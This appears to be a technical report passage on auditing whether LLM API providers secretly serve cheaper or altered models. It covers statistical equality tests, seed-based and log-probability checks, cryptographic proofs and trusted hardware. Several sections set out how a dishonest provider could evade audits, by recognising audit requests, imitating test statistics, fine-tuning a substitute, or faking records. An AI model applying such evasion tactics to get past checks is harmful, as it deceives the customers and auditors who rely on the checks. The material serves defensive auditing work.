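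With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, an equality test would need about 15,600 times as many samples as it would if every request did. At 16%, it would need about 39 times as many. The company's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The misrouted requests also came in runs, because once a user's request had reached the wrong server, later ones in the same exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. An auditor who tested only one session could have found almost all of the requests misrouted or almost none.

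Anthropic said that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load. Users could not have told from the returned text whether the cause of lower quality was a bug or a decision to save money.

Another of the three bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A comparison of averages would barely detect such a rare fault, but a single such answer is enough to show that something is wrong. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

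## Evasion by recognising the audit or imitating the reference

So far, the dishonest provider has chosen at random which requests to send to a cheaper model. If it recognises an auditor's requests, it can instead answer those with the claimed model and everyone else's with the cheaper one, and no test on the auditor's answers will detect the substitution. It could also make the cheaper model imitate the claimed one in whatever respect the test measures.

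*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case from a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a search tool that helps regulators find fraudulent advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements it found. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators without the expense of checking advertisements systematically.

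### What recognition is worth

A provider doesn't have to recognise audits very accurately. Suppose it recognises 90% of audit requests but also misclassifies 5% of ordinary requests as audits. It answers everything it classifies as an audit with the claimed model and the rest with a cheap one. The cheap model then answers 10% of the auditor's requests and 95% of customers' requests. In the yes-or-no example, customers would get a "yes" 51% of the time instead of 70%, while an MMD auditor would need about 4,000 answers each from the endpoint and the reference for an even chance of flagging the endpoint.

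A provider loses little money by mistaking ordinary requests for audits and serving them with the claimed model. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, using it for 95% of requests cuts costs by 85.5%, compared with 90% for using it every time. The provider can therefore afford to treat even slightly suspicious requests as audits.

A provider cannot single out the auditor if the auditor's requests look exactly like everyone else's. Any rule that sends 90% of the auditor's requests to the claimed model then does the same for customers' requests, and the provider saves only 9%. The result of an equality test therefore applies only to requests that the provider cannot distinguish from the auditor's.

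### How conspicuous each test is

Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises questions from public benchmarks and uses the claimed model only for those. They also describe one that substitutes another model less often when requests look like an audit, for example because the same prompt keeps arriving. The table lists the signs of an audit that a provider might notice in each kind of test.

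| Test | What the auditor sends | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Published questions | The provider can look them up |
| MMD (2024 design) | 25 Wikipedia fragments, about ten times each | Repeats, and text that breaks off |
| B3IT | Many one-token prompts, then the same five at every check | Prompts that no customer would send |
| IRIS | One request for a random string, 80 times | Repeats |
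| AgentProv | 20 tool-use tasks, 50 times each | Repeats, and several tools for the same job |
| RUT | 100 ordinary prompts, once each | A 30-token limit on every answer |
| API-TAIL | 200 ordinary prompts, once each | Little, if answers can run to 400 tokens |

A provider can easily detect repeated prompts. Zhu and colleagues point to prompt caching, in which a provider stores computations from recent prompts to reuse if the same text arrives again.

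An MMD auditor can't simply stop repeating prompts, because the test compares answers to the same prompt. AgentProv, Wang and colleagues' MMD test on tool choices, distinguished 98.9% of 630 pairs of models with 10 tasks repeated 25 times each. With 60 tasks repeated five times each, it distinguished only 68.6%, despite using 50 more requests.

Repeats don't prove that a customer is an auditor, since many businesses send the same instructions thousands of times a day. An auditor could imitate such a business, for example by repeatedly asking for the same product description. One-token prompts are harder to disguise as ordinary business use. The risk of being recognised matters less when B3IT is used to detect accidental changes, because nobody is trying to hide those.

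### RUT's claim to be robust by design

Zhu and colleagues claim "by-design robustness to adversarial providers" for RUT. They argue that because RUT sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations, a provider has no pattern to recognise. They consider MMD, benchmarks and questions about the model's identity vulnerable to such recognition.

RUT does avoid repeats, but a provider also knows which account sent the prompts, who pays for that account, when the requests arrived and how many there were. A new account would look unusual if it sent 100 unrelated opening messages within a few minutes, never followed up on an answer and always asked for 30 tokens at temperature 0.5. The prompts could also reveal the audit, because they come from WildChat, a public dataset, and a provider could look them up as easily as benchmark questions. *API-TAIL* takes some of its prompts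 from the same dataset.

The experiments do not test the claim either. In Zhu and colleagues' threat model, the provider's choice of model may depend on the prompt and on earlier requests, but their simulated provider substitutes at random. They acknowledge that they did not test a provider with full knowledge of the method. They suggest that such a provider could use the claimed model for prompts on which the substitute's log-rank scores would look unusual. It would not need to recognise the audit, because it would treat every customer this way. Its savings would depend on how often it had to use the claimed model.

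Later comparisons do not answer this question. The provider in *API-TAIL* also substitutes at random, and the adaptive providers in Wang and colleagues' experiments try to evade AgentProv, not RUT.

### Making an audit harder to recognise

An audit is hardest to recognise when it uses real traffic. RUT and API-TAIL need only one response per prompt, so a business could run them on requests it has already sent and the answers it received. It would make no extra calls, so the provider would have no audit to recognise. The business would still need the model's weights and a record of everything that went into each request, including earlier turns of the conversation. The result would apply to the business's own kind of traffic, which is probably what it cares about most.

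A provider might still give better service to large customers, or to those most likely to check. An outside auditor can guard against this by using many accounts with no visible connection, or by pooling records from many customers. Testing the accounts separately as well as together also helps. Suppose a provider has identified eight of an auditor's ten accounts and serves them the claimed model, but uses a substitute for every request from the other two. If each account sends the same number of requests, the pooled substitution rate is 20%, which reduces the MMD signal to 4% of its full strength. Testing either of the other two accounts alone would give the full signal, though from a tenth of the responses.

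The auditor also needs fresh prompts for each audit, because the provider keeps the old ones in its logs, and publishing them so that others can check the results reveals them to every other provider. The audit dates should also stay secret, since a provider that knows them can serve the claimed model only during the audit.

Godinot and colleagues propose a defence for audits that the provider knows about. In their setting, a regulator checks whether a system that makes yes-or-no decisions favours one group of people over another. If the audit has 400 cases split equally between two groups, a provider can hide a gap one percentage point above the permitted limit by changing two answers.

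The regulator can plant a few check cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance from the provider's public API. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k check cases goes unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

With five check cases and q = 0.8, the regulator catches two changes in 400 only 2% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore have the provider commit to answers for a larger set, say 2,000 cases, and use cryptography to let the regulator read 400 of them without revealing which. By their formula, 220 changes are enough for the provider to pass with 95% probability, and the regulator would catch that many 37% of the time. Fewer changes might be enough, because the formula doesn't give a minimum.

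Hiding the sample would help less with language models, because a provider that substitutes a cheap model can still run the claimed model for all 2,000 prompts, whereas a provider with an unfair system has no fair one to use instead. The check cases are more useful. An auditor could send the same prompts from a declared audit account and an ordinary one, then compare the two sets of answers with MMD. This requires no trusted copy of the model, and rejecting equality would suggest that the provider treats audits differently.

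### Imitating what a test measures

A substitute can pass a test by matching the claimed model only on the features that the test uses. The endpoint that answers "Paris Italy" or "Rome France" passes a test that uses the Hamming kernel, because each word appears in each position as often as it does in the claimed model's answers.

The auditor can close this particular gap by squaring the Hamming score, so that two answers score 4 if both words match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does. The claimed model answers "Paris France" or "Rome Italy", so two of its answers score either 4 or 0, and the average is 2. Two of the endpoint's answers also average 2. An answer from the claimed model always shares exactly one word with an answer from the endpoint, so that pair scores 1. The MMD is now 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, whereas the ordinary Hamming score gives 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.

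The squared score detects differences in pairs of words but still misses some larger patterns. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions at once. The claimed model always gives an even number of yeses and the substitute an odd number, and both are otherwise random. Any two of the three answers then have the same distribution under both models, so the MMD is zero again. Cubing the score would detect this difference, but raising the exponent gives more weight to nearly identical texts, and the kernel approaches the one-hot kernel, which has hardly any statistical power on long answers.

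The tests also differ in how much a substitute has to imitate. To pass MMD with the Hamming kernel, a substitute needs the right probability for every token at every position, separately for each prompt. On prompts the provider has never seen, the obvious way to get those probabilities is to run the claimed model, which eliminates the savings from using a substitute. RUT pools its percentiles over all prompts, so the substitute only needs the right overall mix of predictable and surprising responses. API-TAIL counts only the very surprising ones. It almost never detected long answers from the previous Qwen release on the Qwen developer's own platform, although there is no sign that anyone was trying to evade a test.

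The least conspicuous tests are therefore probably the easiest to imitate. An auditor who chooses one to avoid recognition may make imitation cheaper.

### How AgentProv works

AgentProv compares how often two models pick each of several tools that do the same job. Using no tool counts as a separate outcome. Each request lists the tools in a random order, and their descriptions have similar lengths and wording. The test statistic is the one-hot MMD, summed over 20 tasks. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

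Besides the trial on 36 open-weight models, Wang and colleagues tested nine closed OpenAI models through the company's own API. AgentProv accepted all nine comparisons of a model with itself and rejected all 36 pairs of different models.

In a separate check on 12 open and closed models, the researchers replaced the tool names with random strings or reworded the descriptions. With either change, AgentProv accepted all 12 comparisons of a model with itself and rejected all 66 pairs of different models. The researchers attribute a model's choices to preferences for tools that appeared in its training data, but that can't be the whole explanation if the test works equally well with meaningless names. Models may also differ in how often they fail to call a tool correctly.

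Tool choices change less than text when a provider adds a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues ran five small models with three system prompts, the shortest a single space, and compared each with the same model with no system prompt. AgentProv wrongly rejected one of the 15 comparisons, while RUT rejected eight and MMD rejected ten. With a longer prompt of the kind used in agent software, AgentProv rejected two of six models.

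AgentProv does not check the text a model writes or the arguments it passes to tools, so a substitute could choose the right calendar tool, enter the wrong date and still pass. AgentProv also accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B that both MMD and RUT rejected.

### Providers that try to evade AgentProv

Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini pass as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini pass as GPT-5.4 by adding instructions. The most detailed instructions included examples of the larger model's choices on other tasks. AgentProv rejected the substitutes every time. The examples increased the distance from the claimed model by 28% for GPT-4o-mini and 81% for GPT-5.4-mini.

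Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the tool choices of Qwen2.5-7B for 48 tasks. AgentProv accepted the small model on those tasks but rejected it on 12 new ones, with a p-value of 0.013. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and training on more tasks might improve the imitation on new ones. The provider would pay for the training once and save money on every later request, so imitation could be profitable if it worked on new tasks.

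The p-value on the training tasks was 1.00, which means nearly every random split of the answers produced two groups at least as far apart as the real ones. Two samples from the same model rarely match this closely unless the model picks the same tool almost every time. An auditor could add a second threshold to flag matches that are too close.

The researchers also mixed answers from the claimed model with answers from the substitute. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with distances in units of 0.00001. The predicted distances assume that substitution adds an amount proportional to the square of the substitution rate to the 0.75 that arises by chance when the genuine model is compared with itself.

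| Substitution rate | Measured distance | Predicted distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | – | Rejected |
| 80% | 4.5 | 4.6 | Rejected |
| 70% | 3.6 | 3.7 | Rejected |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | Rejected |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | Accepted |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | Accepted |
| 0% | 0.75 | – | Accepted |

The measurements follow the rule closely. For GPT-5.4, AgentProv accepted the mixture even when 60% of the answers were substituted. Wang and colleagues conclude that substitution has limited benefit because the provider must serve so many genuine answers. But if the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the genuine one, the provider would still cut its costs by 45% in the GPT-4o case and 54% in the GPT-5.4 case.

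Wang and colleagues discuss replay but did not test it. In replay, a provider that recognises a task and knows how often the claimed model picks each tool could reproduce those frequencies exactly, and no test on that task would detect it. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private, replacing them regularly and scoring them separately, so that perfect matches on the public tasks don't dilute the evidence from the private ones.

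Private tasks prevent a provider from preparing answers in advance, but the provider may still recognise them as an audit. Any task that offers several tools for the same job and is sent 50 times looks like an AgentProv audit, even if the wording is new. The provider could then answer it with the claimed model.

### Several statistics, or a secret one

Cai and colleagues suggest combining several weak signals. A substitute model that matches the Hamming features may still have the wrong log-ranks, and one that matches both may call different tools. Imitating several statistics at once should be harder than imitating one, and the auditor can apply MMD with several kernels to the same responses without making more API calls.

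An auditor who runs several tests has to decide how many must reject before an endpoint fails. Wang and colleagues ran MMD, RUT and AgentProv on nine commercial endpoints for open-weight models. MMD rejected eight, RUT seven and AgentProv two. If one rejection is enough, all nine fail, although five showed signs of a hidden system prompt, which could explain some of the rejections. If all three tests must reject, only two endpoints fail, but a dishonest provider can then pass by imitating the reference on just one test statistic.

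To make evasion harder, the auditor must treat a rejection by any one test as a failed audit, so each test must tolerate variation from honest providers on its own. The auditor must also divide the permitted false-alarm rate between the tests, which for three tests at an overall 5% means about 1.7% each. This reduces power somewhat, but much less than leaving a gap in the tests that a provider has learned to exploit.

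An auditor can also keep the test statistic secret, so that the provider can't tailor its responses to the kernel. The auditor must choose the kernel before looking at the responses, because picking the one that shows the largest difference would raise the false-alarm rate. It could prove that it did so by depositing a sealed description of the kernel with a third party beforehand.

Publishing the method along with the verdict lets others check the verdict, but the method is then no longer secret. Old responses from open-weight models remain useful after that, because an auditor who has kept them with the prompts and settings can run the same weights years later and apply a statistic that did not exist when the provider answered.

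## Checks that use more than the returned text

A provider with enough to gain can keep looking for ways to evade a test that uses only the returned text. If the provider supplies more than text, the auditor can rule out some of these evasions. The table lists four kinds of check, starting with the one that requires the least from the provider.

| Check | What the provider supplies | Does the auditor need the weights? | What the auditor has to trust |
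|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | A few numbers with each token | Not for detecting changes | That the numbers are genuine |
| Shared random seed | A seed setting and a known sampling method | Yes | That requests with a seed get the same model as others |
| Proofs for random requests | A commitment with every response, and a proof on demand | No | The proof system, or the hardware that runs it |
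| Trusted hardware | Special chips that sign a record of the software they run | No, but the auditor must know what the record should contain | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

### Log probabilities

An auditor who sees only text has to estimate probabilities by counting answers. In the yes-or-no example, detecting a fall from 70% to 69% takes about 18,000 answers. An endpoint that returns log probabilities would return −0.357 for "yes" before the change and −0.371 after. These values vary a little between identical requests, but if the variation is typically 0.01, ten requests before the change and ten after would detect it almost 90% of the time.

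Chauvin and colleagues turned this into a monitoring method. The auditor repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The test statistic is the absolute difference between each token's earlier and later mean log probability, averaged across tokens, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

On TinyChange, the method had a 0.915 probability of scoring a changed model above an unchanged one, compared with 0.670 for MMD and 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas MMD reliably detected removal only when half the weights were gone. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every method to detect, probably because it changes the model very little. In one small Qwen model, a step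 of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

One such request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while sending MMD's 25 prompts once an hour costs $146. The auditor still has to collect several hours of values before comparing them. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour window with the one before it. B3IT is nearly as sensitive as this method and uses only text.

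The method also detects changes that hardly matter. On one endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. An auditor with the weights could catch a provider that served the wrong model from the start by comparing the API's log probabilities with those from a local copy. The comparison would have to allow for legitimate variation, because Cai and colleagues found that the same model's log probabilities differed between serving programs and graphics cards.

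The main weakness is that the provider calculates these numbers and decides whether to return them. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token monitoring there. A provider could also keep returning stored values after changing the model, or return genuine values only when it recognises an audit.

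An auditor can check the reported log probabilities against the returned text. If an endpoint reports a probability of 0.70 for "yes" but answers "yes" only half the time, the reported probability is false. However, this check needs as many answers as a text-only test, so the auditor loses the advantage of having log probabilities.

### Shared random seeds

Serving software draws random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Many programs choose a token by adding a random amount to each token's raw score and taking the highest total. An auditor who has the weights and knows the seed can repeat this calculation and predict the token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check the endpoint's answers token by token.

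The auditor runs the local model once over the prompt and the endpoint's answer. At each position, let b be the token that the endpoint returned and a the token that the local model would have chosen with the same random numbers. The score is

d = (zₐ + T gₐ) − (z_b + T g_b),

where z is a token's raw score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the tokens match, and otherwise it measures how clearly the local model preferred its own choice. The auditor caps very large values and averages the rest over many tokens.

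In the yes-or-no example, suppose the raw scores are the logarithms of the probabilities and the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". The claimed model's totals are −0.16 and −0.30, so it answers "yes". The altered model gives both answers equal probability, so its totals are −0.49 and 0.21. It answers "no", and the auditor records a score of 0.15.

Over many seeds, these two models disagree on 20% of questions, so the auditor needs 11 questions for a better than 90% chance of seeing a mismatch, compared with about 50 when counting answers. The advantage is greater when the provider substitutes only some responses. If it substitutes 10% of them, 2% of answers mismatch, and about 115 questions are enough instead of 4,600.

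These figures assume that an honest endpoint never produces a mismatch. In practice, rounding causes a few, but Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Mismatches from rounding also tend to have low scores, because they happen when the totals are close.

Matching the seed is much stricter than matching a distribution, because a model could plausibly give many different answers to a prompt, but the seed almost completely determines which one it gives. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B until its text was as predictable, on average, as the original's. A detector based on average predictability then did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the 4-bit model. They cite this result as a weakness of tests like MMD and RUT, but they didn't run either test. RUT uses the whole distribution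 of its scores, so matching the average might not be enough to pass it.

The table gives DiFR's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is an AUROC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for separating altered batches of tokens from unaltered ones. The 8-bit cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
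|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

RUT's audits also used up to 3,000 tokens from the endpoint but failed to detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. That suggests DiFR is more sensitive, though the two tests were evaluated on different models and 8-bit methods.

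The honest batches in the table came from two types of graphics card, which made a small temperature error hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. When the auditor used the same set-up as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error. Karvonen and colleagues also left one serving program out of the honest set for this model because it deviated about as much as the 8-bit cache did.

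Identical hardware can remove this kind of variation. In *EigenAI* (2026), two machines with H100 cards produced exactly the same raw scores and tokens in all 10,000 runs. An auditor with the same set-up as the provider could treat a single different token as evidence of a change. An older A100 card gave slightly different raw scores, so the auditor would need the same type of card as the provider.

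DiFR does not work for closed models, because the auditor needs the weights. The provider must also disclose how it samples and let customers set the seed. If only auditors set seeds, the provider could treat a seed as a sign of an audit.

At temperature zero, the auditor needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B this way, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq, whose endpoint for this model had failed the 2024 audit, now scored close to the 16-bit reference. Silicon Flow scored about the same as a local 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. The other three deviated more, and two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could still pass by serving the claimed model only at temperature zero.

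Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider returns a compressed record of the model's internal state. The record can reveal 4-bit weights within two tokens, without a shared seed, but it shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. They argue that faking the record would cost as much as honest inference, but they also note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as efficiently as it generates new text. If a substitute costs a tenth as much to run, a provider could generate the text with the substitute, process it with the claimed model to produce the record, and still save more than half the cost of honest inference.

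### Proofs for a random sample of requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that keeps the weights secret, so it can cover closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision weights, which is a short code that binds it to the data without revealing the data. It also attaches a commitment to every response, covering the raw scores behind each token.

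The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for a proof only after the answer arrives. By then the provider can't change its record of how it produced the answer, so recognising the audit helps only if it happens before answering. The provider has to prove how far the recorded scores were from those of the weights it committed to, on the same text.

Guo and colleagues flag a response if the two sets of next-token probabilities are more than 0.1 apart in total variation distance at too many of its tokens. For Llama-3-70B, the gap was this large at 0.017% of tokens when the endpoint ran honestly at 16 bits, 1.7% at 8 bits, and 11% when the 8B model answered instead. Because they set the threshold for flagging high to avoid false alarms, the test caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit responses, depending on the model and questions, but at least 42% of responses from a substitute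 model.

An audit can catch a dishonest provider even if it detects only 1% of the altered responses it checks. If a provider alters 10% of responses, each audited request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, so an auditor who checks 3,000 requests a day expects three detections. Guo and colleagues reject the provider if a day has at least four detections, which has a probability of about 35%. The provider's chance of passing every day for a month is then roughly 1 in 500,000.

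The daily rule works much less well at low substitution rates. A provider that altered 1% of responses would have less than a 1% chance of failing even once in the month. If the auditor instead pooled the month's 90,000 audits and rejected the provider at eight or more detections, the chance of catching it would be about 68%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per response, an honest provider would fail this pooled test about once in 200,000 months.

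That false-alarm rate is an extrapolation from a curve that Guo and colleagues fitted to the most extreme values. They saw no false alarms in a few thousand honest responses, which by itself rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would fail the daily test about 35% of the time.

Recording and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. A provider that answers billions of requests a day can handle 3,000 such proofs, but a small one might struggle. The prototype ran its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so it still requires trust in the chip maker, although the paper presents the method as working without trusted hardware.

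Cryptographic proofs avoid that trust but take more computing time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single inference with Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, although anyone could check the proof in 46 seconds. Most of the time was spent running the model in integer arithmetic, which the proof required. The proof itself took about 21 minutes to create and covered only five of the model's 163 sections.

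*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids integer arithmetic by checking random parts of the ordinary computation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics card. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

### Trusted hardware

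A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures it, usually by calculating a hash, and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets a customer check the signed measurement before sending any prompts.

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 card with and without this protection. With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell 2.88%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell 15.38%, from 117 to 99. The 2.88% figure matters more to a commercial provider, which serves many customers at once.

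*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing reduced performance by about 1% to 3% on the newer B200 cards after careful configuration, and by 30% to 40% with standard serving software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in showing that the technology has little effect on performance.

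Attestation covers every request, so substituting a few responses or recognising audits no longer helps the provider. This works only if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

The customer also needs to know which measurement to expect. Cai and colleagues say this requires open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of model weights. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open-weight model. For a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the provider is running the file it declared, so customers still have to trust the provider's description of that file.

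Cai and colleagues point out that this moves trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. But the provider often has physical access to the machine, and manufacturers do not promise to protect against physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards designs that give up protection against such attacks to keep overhead low.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device attached to the memory bus. Intel repeated in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics cards. A provider would find carrying out this attack much harder than quietly changing a model setting, but attestation alone cannot rule it out.

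Trusted hardware is becoming more common. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are using it to build confidential inference services. These services mainly protect customers' data, but customers could also use the hardware's attestation to check which model is running.

### When a text-only test is still the right choice

All these checks need the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest provider has little reason to give. A researcher, journalist or customer can run an equality test without asking permission, as long as they have a reference to compare the API's output with.

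A text-only test is also a cheap first screen. An auditor could test dozens of endpoints for a few dollars and request seeds or proofs only from the providers whose endpoints fail. Since a stronger check follows, the auditor can accept more false alarms in return for more power. Endpoints that pass may still serve a small share of responses from a different model, so the auditor should also run the stronger check on a random sample of them.

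An equality test can be useful even when an endpoint is attested. If the provider's approved software contains the wrong chat template, the hardware will still attest to that software. Comparing the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted reference could reveal the mistake.
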